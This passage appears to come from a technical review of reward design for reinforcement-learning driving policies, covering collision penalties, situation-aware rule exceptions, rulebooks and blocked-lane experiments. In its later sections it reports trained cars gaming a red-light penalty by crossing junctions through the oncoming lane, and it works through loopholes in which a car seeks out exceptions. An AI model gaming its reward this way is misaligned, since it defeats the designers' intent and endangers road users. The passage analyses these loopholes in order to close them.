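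The paper's own method also learned from 200 recorded attempts by a human driver, who succeeded only about 15% of the time. It imitated a recorded action only when that action had a higher estimated value than the policy's own choice, and it added successful new attempts to the recordings. It succeeded in 81.8% of runs, compared with 0.4% for plain imitation of the recordings. These results suggest that even poor demonstrations can help if the learner is selective about what it imitates.

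Knox and colleagues suggest starting reinforcement learning from a policy that can already drive. If that policy averages 10 km between crashes, the penalty can reach 10r before moving earns less than parking, compared with 0.05r for the beginner. The driving system in *MindDrive* (2025) learned from demonstrations first, then from reinforcement learning that penalised collisions, running red lights, straying from the road or route, and ignoring stop signs. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 5.79 percentage points, so the penalties didn't teach the car to stay still.

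A good starting policy can also make new skills quick to learn. Cornelisse and colleagues built 13 scenes in which the goals lay behind the cars, which was rare in training. Their trained cars reached 53.5% of these goals. After 15 minutes of further training on the same scenes, the cars reached every goal, although this doesn't show how they would do in new scenes of that kind.

Even so, a penalty of 248,000 points can't be used from the start of training. If the car earns 10 points per kilometre, the starting policy would already have to be as safe as human drivers in San Francisco for driving to score no worse than standing still.

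### Raising the penalty as the car improves

Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a penalty strict enough for real roads would block learning. They reply that the true reward can keep the strict penalty while training starts with a much smaller one and gradually raises it. This is a temporary form of reward shaping, and once the penalty reaches its full value, the optimal policies are again those of the true reward. They report no experiment with this strategy.

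The indifference point suggests how fast to raise the crash penalty C. Moving stays worthwhile only while C is below r times the distance the car currently averages between crashes. If r is 10 points per kilometre, the limit is 0.5 points for a car that crashes every 50 metres, 10 for one that crashes every kilometre, and 280 for one that crashes every 28 km.

The later increases would be harder to time, because a designer would have to simulate tens of thousands of kilometres to estimate the crash rate. Very large penalties for very rare events also make the learning signal noisy, which is one reason to use the constrained methods covered later.

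Qiu and colleagues come close to testing the idea. Over the course of training, they multiplied the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road by up to 2.69, while gradually reducing the progress reward to zero. The policy trained with this curriculum had a success rate of 96.3% on 512 recorded highway scenes it had not seen in training, compared with 83.9% for a version trained without it. Its rate of collisions with the road edge was 1.2%, compared with 7.8%.

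However, the full curriculum also made traffic denser, added lane changes and tightened the conditions for the full goal reward, so the rising penalties may explain little of the improvement. A factor of 2.69 is also far smaller than the factor of about 500,000 between half a point and 248,000.

*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) changed the reward weights over five stages while lengthening routes from 10–20 metres to 100–150 metres. The weight on progress fell from 1 to 0.75, while the weight on following the route rose from 0.2 to 1 and the weight on traffic rules from 0 to 1. The finished policy reached its goal in 99 of 100 drives without other traffic in the CARLA town where it had trained. In a separate test, the success rate was 55% with both the reward schedule and the curriculum turned off.

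Saleem and Kim kept the crash penalty at 60 points at every stage, so their work does not test rising collision penalties. The reward for arriving grew during training from about 75 points to between 1,040 and 1,560, so the crash penalty fell from about 80% of that reward to about 5%, the reverse of what Knox and colleagues propose. Saleem and Kim also penalised cars for standing still for more than a second or two away from red lights, which itself discourages freezing.

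The red-light penalty applied only from the third stage onwards, and the finished policy still ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met across eight towns. One possible reason is that the penalty was only 8 points, compared with a goal reward of more than 1,000.

A car may stop freezing but still drive badly, as did one of the comparison policies in Saleem and Kim. It had a fixed reward that covered lane keeping, heading, speed and collision avoidance. In 20 drives on the shortest routes, it arrived twice, crashed four times, and got stuck or ran out of time 14 times. By the final stage, it crashed in 80% of its drives, though the routes had also become longer. These results come from a single training run.

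### Experiments that vary the collision penalty

The most direct test would be to train the same car several times, changing only the collision penalty (for example, 1, 10 and 100 points). Such experiments are rare at best, and no driving study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run one, though two come fairly close.

*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* varies one reward weight at a time but leaves the crash penalty at 50 points. These are the success rates in the skid-recovery task:

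| Weight varied | Low | Standard | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from obstacles (0.4, 0.8, 1.2) | 78% | 81.8% | 65% |
| Progress (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 59% | 81.8% | 73% |
| Comfort and stability (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 38% | 81.8% | 66% |

The low and high settings each had only 100 test runs, so the difference between 78% and 81.8% could easily be chance. The drop to 65% is probably real, and the paper suggests that the heavier safety weight made the policy too cautious. Halving the progress weight lowered success even more. A skidding car can't just park, so these results are more relevant to excessive caution than to freezing.

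*DriveVLM-RL* reports results for three policies retrained without any collision penalty. The table gives averages over three training runs, tested on ten routes.

| Policy | Success with penalty | Success without | Collisions per drive with penalty | Collisions per drive without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for smooth driving | 40% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Reward from fixed scene descriptions | 40% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
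| The paper's own method | 57% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

None of the three policies froze with the penalty in place, and removing it changed the results by less than the typical variation between training runs. The experiment also changed the termination rules so that hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist no longer ended the drive. Hitting another vehicle still ended it early, and that implicit penalty may explain why removing the explicit one made so little difference.

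## What makes a reward situation-aware

A penalty in a driving reward is situation-aware if the number of points subtracted ever changes when the breach stays the same and everything else varies. Every driving reward depends on the situation in a weaker sense, since even a conservative reward subtracts points for a line crossing only when the car crosses a line.

### Three grades of situation-awareness

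In the weakest grade, the penalty varies with a measured quantity m:

−D · g(m)

For the solid line, m could be the number of seconds until the next oncoming car arrives. With D = 2 and g(m) = min(1, 5/m), the penalty for crossing is the full 2 points when that car is 5 seconds away or less, and 0.5 points when it is 20 seconds away. This penalizes reckless crossings more than careful ones, but the reduction is the same whether the lane ahead is blocked or the agent has no reason to cross.

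In the middle grade, the designer lists types of situation, such as "lane clear" and "lane blocked", and gives each type c its own weights:

R = Σ wᵢ(c) · rᵢ(s, a)

Here rᵢ is one part of the reward, such as progress or lane keeping, and depends on the state s and the action a. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested a reward of this kind on blocked lanes in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*. They cut the lane-keeping weight to a tenth near an obstacle.

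In the strongest grade, a rule stops applying altogether:

R = progress − Σ Dᵢ · vᵢ(s, a) · (1 − eᵢ(c))

The term vᵢ is 1 when the car breaks rule i, and eᵢ(c) is 1 when situation c is an exception to that rule. An exception sets the rule's weight to zero, which can lead to different driving from a small weight such as a tenth. With a small weight, the car still loses a little reward for every metre it drives in the oncoming lane, so it does better by returning early. A weight of zero removes the line rule's incentive to return while the exception lasts. The collision penalty stays at full strength, so the car still has to watch for oncoming traffic.

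A rule can also be overridden because a higher-ranked rule has already determined the choice. This requires ranking the rules instead of summing them, and rulebooks, described below, provide such a ranking.

### The policy has to see the situation

A reward whose weights change is still an ordinary reward function. Let s̃ = (s, c) be the state with the situation attached, and define

R̃(s̃, a) = Σ wᵢ(c) · rᵢ(s, a)

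The formula for R̃ has one more input but stays the same throughout training and driving. Standard learning algorithms apply as long as the next state and situation depend only on the current ones and on the action. If c follows from s, as when the state already includes the van's position and the fact that it is parked, the designer doesn't need to add anything. Knox and colleagues suggest that a single reward function could also cover differences between regions and between the people a car serves, if the observation includes that context.

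However, the state can include c without the car's sensors detecting it. Suppose the camera shows a stationary van ahead. The car may cross the line to pass the van if the van is parked, but not if it is waiting at a red light around the bend. For simplicity, let passing earn 5 points in either case and waiting earn 0. The line penalty is 2 points when the exception applies and 20 when it doesn't.

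A car that can tell the vans apart passes the parked ones for a return of +3 and waits behind the rest. A car that can't tell them apart sometimes loses 2 points and sometimes 20 for what looks like the same action in the same place. If a share q of the vans are parked, its average penalty is 2q + 20(1 − q), or 20 − 18q:

| Share of vans that are parked | Average line penalty | Average return from passing | Best policy |
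|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | −6 | Wait behind every van |
| 80% | 5.6 | −0.6 | Wait behind every van |
| 90% | 3.8 | +1.2 | Pass every van |

The switch comes at about 83%. In effect, the car learns from a conservative reward whose penalty depends on the mix of training scenes. A designer who trained mostly on blocked lanes to teach the exception could instead teach the car to ignore the line.

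Memory can help, because a policy that uses past observations can learn that a van is probably parked if it hasn't moved for several minutes. Some designs also avoid most of the problem because the policy can see the relevant object. Bogdoll and colleagues use the simulator's records to trigger the lower weights. Their policy sees only an overhead image, but the obstacle appears in it, so the policy can probably infer most of what it needs. Using the simulator's records is harmless in itself, because the reward is needed only during training. On a real road, however, the policy would have to recognise the exception from its sensors.

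### Weights that change for other reasons

The temporary shaping described earlier, which raises the crash penalty as the car improves, also changes the weights, but based on the car's skill rather than its surroundings. Knox and colleagues argue that the true reward should not depend on how well the current policy drives. Their objection doesn't apply to situation weights, which don't depend on the policy's skill, but it is relevant to the penalty multipliers that constrained reinforcement learning adjusts automatically, which a later section covers.

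In other designs the user chooses the weights. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) switches between three rewards depending on whether the passenger asks for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop, so two cars in identical traffic can have different rewards. Reward conditioning, also covered later, extends this to many weightings. Here too the policy has to receive the user's choice as an input, or it will learn to optimize the average of the rewards.

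A reward can depend on both the passenger's choice and the scene. If the passenger selects the fast-driving reward, the car gains points for stopping at a red light or a pedestrian crossing and loses the same number for stopping unnecessarily.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used to specify how its cars should behave in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They designed it for planners, which compare possible paths and pick one, and researchers later adapted it for reinforcement learning.

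A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each outcome x a violation score r(x), which is zero if the outcome fully complies with the rule and positive otherwise. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road. Censi and colleagues prefer scores that still distinguish between outcomes after the car has broken the rule. If a 45 km/h speed limit scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has gone over the limit can't improve its score by slowing down. If the score is the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner lowers it. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies as the score. They don't forbid any outcome outright, because every available outcome may be bad and the car still has to choose one.

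The priority order is a pre-order, so a rule can rank above another, tie with it, or have no ranking relative to it. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When every rule has its own rank, outcomes are compared one rule at a time from the top down, and the first rule on which their scores differ determines which outcome is better. This is called strict priority, or lexicographic order.

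One of their examples is close to the blocked-lane problem. A car meets an obstacle and has four possible paths, where a score of 1 is a violation:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: straight ahead | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: squeezes past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d: crosses further over, on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 |

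Avoiding blockage has the highest priority and a short path the lowest, so path a always comes last and c always ranks above d. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. A rulebook can also leave those two rules unranked. Then b and c are not comparable, and the engineers can choose either. When Censi and colleagues swapped the order of the two rules in nuTonomy's planner, the planned path went from staying inside the lane to crossing its boundary.

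This rulebook produces an exception without changing any weights. The car leaves its lane because avoiding blockage outranks lane keeping, and on a clear road it gains nothing by crossing. But the result depends on the ranking. If lane keeping ranks above progress and the van leaves no room to pass within the lane, the car waits indefinitely, however valuable the destination is. If progress ranks above lane keeping, the car might drive round a queue at a red light, unless the designer defines blockage to exclude queues.

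Rankings can also encode contested moral judgements. In another test, the planner received false data showing that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead and were moving slowly towards the car, leaving no way to avoid a collision. When all collisions counted alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When the ranking gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic. Censi and colleagues think regulators, not engineers, should set such priorities.

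### Strict priority against a weighted sum

Suppose the car behind the van has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing if it passes. Arrival is worth 8.2 points at the moment of crossing, the line penalty is 2 and the crash penalty is 1,000. Under the weighted sum, passing scores about 8.2 − 2 − 0.1 = 6.1 points and waiting scores 0, so the car passes. Under strict priority with collisions at the top, the car waits, because the chance of a crash is 0.0001 if it passes and 0 if it waits, regardless of the value of arriving.

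Raising the crash penalty above about 62,000 points makes waiting the better choice under the weighted sum too. But if the chance of a crash then falls to 1 in 100,000, perhaps because the road is clearer, passing becomes the better choice again under the weighted sum, though not under strict priority. No finite penalty produces the same choice under both rules at every level of risk.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) define an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. The axiom conflicts with continuity, a standard assumption of utility theory that guarantees a reward has an indifference point. Under Safety First, the reward has no indifference point and needs two components that are compared in order.

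Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more broadly, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several objectives only if that ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. A ranking that gives some objectives strict priority over others doesn't, except in degenerate cases, such as when all the objectives agree. They also show that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some ordinary reward. A designer could therefore find a reward whose best policy handles the van exactly as a rulebook would. That reward would still put some worse policies in the wrong order, which matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

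A weighted sum can reproduce strict priority in a narrower setting. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) treats each rule as either satisfied or broken and uses weights that grow exponentially with priority. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a path that satisfies only the top rule scores 4, while one that satisfies only the other two scores 3. This works when the planner knows how each path will turn out, but it can fail when outcomes are uncertain. A path with a 99% chance of satisfying all three rules and a 1% chance of breaking them all averages 6.93, so it outscores a path that is certain to satisfy only the top rule. Under strict priority, the second path would rank higher because it carries no risk of breaking the top rule.

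If avoiding collisions took strict priority over every other goal, nearly every car would stay parked, because leaving a parking space adds some risk. Designers of practical systems therefore have to decide which differences in risk are small enough to ignore.

### Do exceptions need their own weights?

The case for situation-aware rewards depends on three premises: traffic rules have exceptions, fixed weights handle those exceptions badly, and designers can specify the situations in advance.

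Traffic rules clearly have exceptions. Bogdoll and colleagues note that German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but allows it when the lane is blocked. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and points out that an ambulance on duty may need to drive against the traffic. It also describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Many people would probably not accept the puddle as a legitimate exception, so agreeing that exceptions exist doesn't settle which ones a reward should include.

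A reward function with fixed weights already allows exceptions whenever the reward for completing the drive exceeds the penalty for breaking a rule. In the example with a 2-point line penalty, the car crossed the line to pass the van and earned a return of +6.2 without any change in the weights. A fixed penalty is a problem only if it has to permit some crossings and prevent others that gain just as much.

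Suppose the car also meets a slow tractor that it cannot legally pass on this road. Arrival earns 10 points and γ = 0.99. Overtaking would cut the time to arrival from 100 steps to 20.

| Situation | Gain from crossing | Should the car cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Parked van, destination 20 steps away | 8.2 | Yes |
| Slow tractor | 4.5 | No |
| Parked van, destination 100 steps away | 3.7 | Yes |

A fixed penalty must be above 4.5 points to stop the car from overtaking the tractor and below 3.7 to let it pass the van when the destination is far away, so no fixed penalty works for both. A situation-aware penalty of 5 points, reduced to 0.5 when the lane is blocked, produces the right behavior in all three cases.

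The conflict comes from discounting. With γ = 0.997, the value that Bogdoll and colleagues used, overtaking the tractor gains about 2.0 points and passing the van on the longer route gains about 7.4, so any fixed penalty between those numbers deters the first but still allows the second. Without discounting or a time penalty, overtaking the tractor gains nothing. A designer whose fixed penalty fails should probably try changing the discount factor before adding a list of situations.

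A better argument for a situation-aware penalty is that it makes passing easier to learn. Suppose crossing the line incurs a 6-point penalty whether or not the car completes the pass, a completed pass earns 8.2 points, and a failed one earns nothing. Even without a crash penalty, crossing has a positive average return only if the car completes more than 73% of its attempts. If the penalty falls to 0.6 when the lane is blocked, the threshold is about 7%. A skilled driver would pass the van under either reward, but a beginner is much more likely to learn how under the lower penalty. The experiments on blocked lanes in the next section can test this directly.

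Designers can specify the situations in a simulator with one kind of obstacle, but it is doubtful that they can in more complex settings. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production software and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly argue in their 2024 review that rewards that switch according to features of the scene seem to work in simple scenarios, but that realistic ones require many more conditions and a lot of expert knowledge.

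Mistakes in the specification also create incentives. If any stationary object within 20 metres counts as a blocked lane, a car can get the lower penalty by creeping up behind a queue at a red light. If the definition is too narrow, the car may stay behind the van.

### The 2024 review and the designs that followed

In that review, Abouelazm and colleagues criticised driving rewards for two main reasons. Most of the rewards simply added up their parts, with or without weights, so they had no real way to settle conflicts between objectives. The rewards also did not account for context. Target speeds, for example, typically followed the speed limit regardless of traffic or weather, and no reward had a mechanism for relaxing traffic rules. They concluded that none of the papers they reviewed had made its reward context-aware.

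That conclusion is hard to reconcile with another passage of the review, which lists five papers that assign different rewards depending on features of the current state. At least some of these probably count as situation-aware by the definition used here. The criticism is more convincing for the broader kinds of context the review emphasises, such as the region, the weather, or whether the car is on a city street or a motorway.

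The review proposes three remedies: rulebooks, including the context in the policy's input, and reward machines. A reward machine consists of stages, each with its own reward, and rules for moving between them. For the van, the stages might be "lane clear", "lane blocked", "passing" and "returning". The policy would need the current stage as an input, for the same reason that it needs to be given whether the van is parked.

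The two criticisms need different fixes. Changing the weights with the situation accounts for context, but the objectives are still added together. A strict ranking avoids adding them, but it can be the same in every situation. Bogdoll and colleagues, who include two of the review's three authors, chose situation-dependent weights. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and colleagues ranked the objectives and then turned the ranks into fixed weights. Rulebooks often rank progress last, but Abouelazm and colleagues placed it just below traffic rules because they consider a substantial weight on progress effective in reinforcement learning.

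In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) object that both designs still reduce the ranking to a single number. Their method estimates separate returns for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. At each level, it discards actions that are clearly worse than another available action, then compares the rest at the next level. It treats differences smaller than a set tolerance as ties, because otherwise a negligible gain in clearance could outweigh a lot of progress and leave the car stationary.

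In CARLA tests at junctions without traffic lights, with three training runs per policy, the method succeeded in 64% of drives in the densest traffic and collided in 35%. A similar learner trained on a weighted sum succeeded in 43% and collided in 54%. The tolerance still needs tuning, a drawback the 2024 review had criticized in earlier ranking methods. Raising the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the success rate in the densest traffic from 64% to 46%.

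These results support a ranking over a fixed sum, but they are not evidence for situation-awareness, because the order of priorities never changes. Lane keeping also ranks above progress, so the ranking would favour waiting behind the van unless the difference in lane keeping happened to be small enough to count as a tie under the tolerance.

Chang and colleagues let the order of their rules change with the situation. The 19 rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and reordered whole groups. They then compared the rulebooks with human judgements about which of two recorded paths was better, across 92 scenarios. One fixed order matched these judgements about 81% of the time, and orders tailored to each scenario matched about 86%. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The fixed order ranked swerving away to gain clearance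 above holding course, but most people preferred the car to hold its course.

The improvement may be partly overfitting, because the tailored orders were chosen to match the judgements in each scenario. A logistic regression, which compares paths by a weighted sum of their features, reached 79%, so the fixed ranking had little or no advantage over a weighted sum. Chang and colleagues also left out progress and comfort because of dataset limits, so their comparison doesn't cover the choice at the van between making progress and staying behind the line.

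## The direct comparison in scenarios with a blocked lane

One experiment has directly tested whether a lower line penalty makes passing easier to learn. Bogdoll and colleagues trained cars to get around obstacles under a conservative reward function and a situation-aware version of it, which cuts the weights of two of the three rules to a tenth near the obstacle. Their paper is based on Qin's (2023) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, which gives several details the paper omits.

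### The obstacles and the controls

The benchmark has 1,000 short scenes in CARLA. Each has an 80-metre route with a vehicle or other object on it, at least 5 metres from either end. Qin used 800 scenes for training and the other 200 for evaluation. Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions oncoming traffic, and *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) calls the scenes "low-complexity".

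The car's input is an overhead image, 128 pixels square, that shows the road, the car, the obstacle and the planned route. Training lasts 40,000 steps. The first 3,000 take place on roads without obstacles, so that the car can learn to follow its lane before it has to leave it. After that, a drive ends when the car crashes, reaches the end of the route or runs out of steps.

Bogdoll and colleagues used two learning algorithms, DreamerV3 and Rainbow (an improved version of DQN). They also compared two kinds of action. Under direct control, the car chooses an acceleration and a steering rate at every step. Under trajectory planning, it chooses a sideways position, and software computes a smooth path there and follows it. The available positions are 1.75 metres (half a lane) apart. Once the car has left its lane, it can only hold its position or return to the lane centre.

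Every planned trajectory has the same target speed of 10 metres per second, and the controller keeps the speed roughly steady. A car that plans trajectories therefore can't stop behind the obstacle and has to go round it or crash. Only the cars with direct control could wait, so only they could freeze.

### Points for waiting, crossing and crashing

A car earns 60 points for finishing the route in its own lane, 10 for finishing outside it, and nothing otherwise. It loses 1 point for every metre it drives slower than 10 km/h or faster than 50 km/h. This penalty depends on distance, so a stationary car loses nothing, however long it waits.

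The three rules add the following:

R_rules = −C · (collision) − ρ · k · (metres outside the lane) − ρ · (metres off the road)

C is the crash penalty and k scales the lane penalty. In the conservative version, ρ is always 1. In the situation-aware version, ρ falls to 0.1 when the planned trajectory starts or ends within 10 metres of the obstacle. The crash penalty is the same in both.

The paper gives no value for C or k. Qin doesn't give C either, but sets k to the car's current sideways distance from the lane centre. A car that is a full lane over, at 3.5 metres, then loses 3.5 points for every metre it drives. (The printed formula doesn't specify that the distance counts as positive on both sides. Otherwise, leaving the lane on one side would earn points.)

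Suppose the car spends 20 metres outside its lane, all of it close enough to the obstacle for the lower weights to apply. For simplicity, let it stay at a constant distance from the lane centre and ignore discounting, which at γ = 0.997 takes about 14% off a reward 50 steps away. A full-lane crossing then loses 70 points under the conservative reward and 7 under the situation-aware one. Adding the 60 points for finishing gives these returns:

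| Outcome | Conservative | Situation-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until time runs out | 0 | 0 |
| Cross by a full lane, k = 3.5 | −10 | +53 |
| Cross by half a lane, k = 1.75 | +25 | +56.5 |
| Cross, if k were simply 1 | +40 | +58 |
| Hit the obstacle without leaving the lane | −C | −C |

Whether the conservative reward already favours crossing thus depends on k, which the paper doesn't give. If k is 1, the reward strongly favours crossing. With Qin's formula, it favours moving over by half a lane, but a full-lane crossing only if that crossing is shorter than about 17 metres. A real car moves across gradually, which would lower the penalty somewhat.

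For a car with direct control, the situation-aware reward could therefore change the best policy from waiting to passing. A car that plans trajectories cannot wait, so passing is its best policy under both rewards as long as C is above 10. For that car, the lower weights mainly affect how easily it learns.

Suppose a beginner's attempt to pass succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt incurs the full lane penalty as well as the crash penalty. Trying to pass is better than driving straight into the obstacle when

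p > (lane penalty) / (60 + C)

If C were 100, the beginner would need to complete 44% of its attempts under the conservative reward but only about 4% under the situation-aware one.

### Six trained models

Bogdoll and colleagues measured how far along the route each car got and gave each drive a finished score: 1 for reaching the end in the right lane, 0.5 for reaching it in the wrong place on the road, and 0 otherwise. They trained six models:

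| Algorithm | Actions | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Direct control | Conservative | Failed |
| Rainbow | Direct control | Situation-aware | No clear improvement |
| DreamerV3 | Direct control | Conservative | Failed |
| DreamerV3 | Direct control | Situation-aware | No clear improvement |
| DreamerV3 | Trajectories | Conservative | Large improvement |
| DreamerV3 | Trajectories | Situation-aware | Faster learning and a higher final score |

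The four models with direct control had finished scores close to 0 throughout training. Switching DreamerV3 to trajectories produced by far the largest gain, and the situation-aware reward then raised the scores further. Qin reports that the best version completed more than 70% of its evaluation drives and that its learning levelled off after about 35,000 steps. The gain from the reward alone appears only as a gap between two learning curves, and its size is not given in either the paper or the thesis.

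Trajectories probably helped so much because they make a successful pass far easier to find by chance. A single trajectory can produce a whole lane change, while direct control takes a series of commands, each chosen from nine combinations of acceleration and steering (25 in Qin's description). If a pass required ten particular commands in a row, a car choosing at random from nine would find it about once in 3.5 billion tries. The real odds are better because many different sequences would work.

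Taking away the option to stop may also have helped. A direct-control car earns a reward of 0 for standing still, which is better than crashing, so some of those cars may have stopped and stayed put. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often they crashed and how often they ran out of time.

The same difficulty may explain why the situation-aware reward did not help with direct control. It changes the penalties only near the obstacle, which is little help to a car that can't yet steer reliably along the road.

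### How much of the gain comes from situation-awareness

There were six models for six versions, which suggests one training run per version. Qin tested the models every 400 steps on 20 drives. If a model's true success rate were 70%, chance would typically move a 20-drive result by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The situation-aware curve stayed above the conservative one over many tests, so this noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But one of the two training runs may have gone better by chance, and only repeated training could rule that out.

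A bigger problem is that the experiment has no version with the lane and road weights at 0.1 everywhere. With those weights, the car would also lose 7 points on the 20-metre crossing, and it would probably learn to pass just as easily. It would also have little reason to leave its lane on the clear parts of the route, because leaving would gain nothing and still lose some points. The experiment is therefore evidence that a weaker lane penalty helps a car learn to pass an obstacle, but it doesn't show that the penalty has to depend on the situation.

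Separating the two would require scenes where crossing saves time but is wrong, as in the earlier example of the slow tractor. In this experiment, the car is allowed to pass the obstacle in every evaluation scene.

The choice of reward values could also have favoured one version. Bogdoll and colleagues set the values after a small set of experiments, and Qin says that the rule coefficients often came from intuition and needed repeated tuning. If most of that tuning took place with the exception switched on, the conservative version was tested with values chosen for the situation-aware version.

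In his dissertation, Bogdoll describes the same experiment without new training runs. He claims that the method can improve any reinforcement learning algorithm because it changes only the reward. This is too strong because, although the reward can be attached to any algorithm, it made no clear difference in these tests to Rainbow or to DreamerV3 with direct control.

### Where the cars still crashed

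Most of the failures happened when cars returned to their lane too early and hit the obstacle. Qin also shows a car that changed lanes too late, and one that left the road and hit something beside it.

The reward favours returning quickly, but probably not strongly enough to explain the early returns. Near the obstacle, returning 5 metres sooner saves 1.75 points, while a crash loses the car 60 points on top of the crash penalty. Returning sooner therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the risk of a crash by less than 3 percentage points. Qin suspects instead that the variety of obstacles made it hard for DreamerV3 to judge when to move. The coarse controls may have contributed, since a car outside its lane can't move partway back and check again.

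The reward is a more likely culprit when a car leaves the road. The situation-aware version relaxes the rule against leaving the road as well as the lane rule. Compare two ways round an obstacle, both 20 metres long and 3.5 metres from the lane centre:

| Way round | Conservative penalty | Situation-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Through the next lane | 70 | 7 |
| Off the road | 90 | 9 |

The conservative reward favours the road by 20 points, and the situation-aware one by only 2. Yet the legal exception behind the experiment covers crossing a solid line, not driving on the pavement.

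Qin accepts that staying on the road should generally come before staying in the lane, but ranks the two rules equally because a car that leaves the road breaks both and so is penalized more. This works at full weight, but much less well when both weights fall to a tenth. Relaxing only the lane rule would restore the 20-point difference, with a penalty of 7 for entering the next lane and 27 for leaving the road.

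### False obstacles

The simulator always provided the obstacle's correct location. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that a separate module could provide it instead. The following calculations explore what happens when that module is wrong. They use the experiment's coefficients, with Qin's lane factor, but are not test results.

Suppose a detector sometimes reports an obstacle on a clear road during training. The car then loses 7 points instead of 70 for driving 20 metres in the next lane. It still does best to stay in its own lane, because on a clear road it can finish there without any penalty.

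The false alarm matters when there is something to gain by crossing. If the reward also included 20 points for the time saved by overtaking a slow vehicle, overtaking would lower the total reward by 50 points with the penalty at full weight, but raise it by 13 points with the penalty relaxed.

If the false alarms are random and the car can't recognise them, it learns from the average penalty. That average is 70 − 63f, where f is the share of cases that are false alarms. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only when f is above 79%, a rate few designers would accept in a detector.

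Systematic errors are more dangerous. A detector that mistakes slow vehicles for stationary ones could have a very low overall error rate and still relax the line rule nearly every time the car got stuck behind a tractor. The car would then learn to overtake tractors across a solid line.

Missed obstacles do less damage to the final policy. If the detector misses a share m of real obstacles, a full-lane pass returns 53 − 63m on average, which stays positive until m reaches 0.84. Learning would probably slow well before that.

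On a real road, a false alarm can affect the car only through what the policy perceives, so a car that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle may swerve round it whichever reward it trained on. But the situation-aware reward could make the swerve wider, because staying within half a lane instead of taking a full lane saves only 3.5 points over 20 metres under the relaxed reward, compared with 35 under the conservative one.

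The full crash penalty is meant to keep the car clear of oncoming traffic, but if the training scenes had none, as their descriptions suggest, training gave the car no incentive to check for it. Any crossing into the oncoming lane would then be dangerous, whether the obstacle was real or not.

### Cars that look for an exception

A car could also learn to put itself in situations where the rules are relaxed. Being near an obstacle earns no points in this reward, but it lowers the penalty for breaking the relaxed rules. For a car that is a full lane over, the penalty falls by 3.15 points per metre, or 63 points over 20 metres.

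Suppose that driving 20 metres in the oncoming lane would save time worth 30 points. On a clear road, the penalty would be 70 points, so the car would lose 40 overall. Beside a parked vehicle, the exception would reduce the penalty to 7 points. If a detour past that vehicle would lose another 10 points, the car would still gain 30 − 7 − 10 = 13. The best policy is then to take the detour and use the exception to save time rather than to get past the vehicle.

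This couldn't happen in the experiment, because each scene had one short route, a fixed obstacle and no reward for saving time. It becomes possible on longer drives where the car can choose its route.

The distance-based penalty has another loophole in both versions. A car that stops in the oncoming lane incurs no penalty while stationary because it covers no distance. A penalty per second would close this loophole.

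Trained cars have exploited penalties that apply only in certain places. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, cars learned to avoid a red-light penalty by crossing the junction through the oncoming lane, which is more dangerous than the offence the penalty was meant to prevent. The paper proposes an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red by any route. For blocked lanes, a designer could similarly penalise a car for making oncoming drivers brake, whether or not an exception is in force.

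### Rules against no rules in ordinary traffic

An earlier experiment gives better evidence that rule penalties can change how cars drive, though it doesn't compare conservative and situation-aware rewards. In *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train 40 simulated cars, all sharing one policy, on a small network of roads and junctions. They ran 20 trials.

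At each step, a car's reward was its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 for each rule it was breaking. One rule limited cars to a fifth of the maximum speed at junctions, and another required a safe distance from the car in front. The third required cars to keep right, but only when the visible part of the lane to the right was clear. This condition created an exception for overtaking, and the policy could observe directly when the exception applied.

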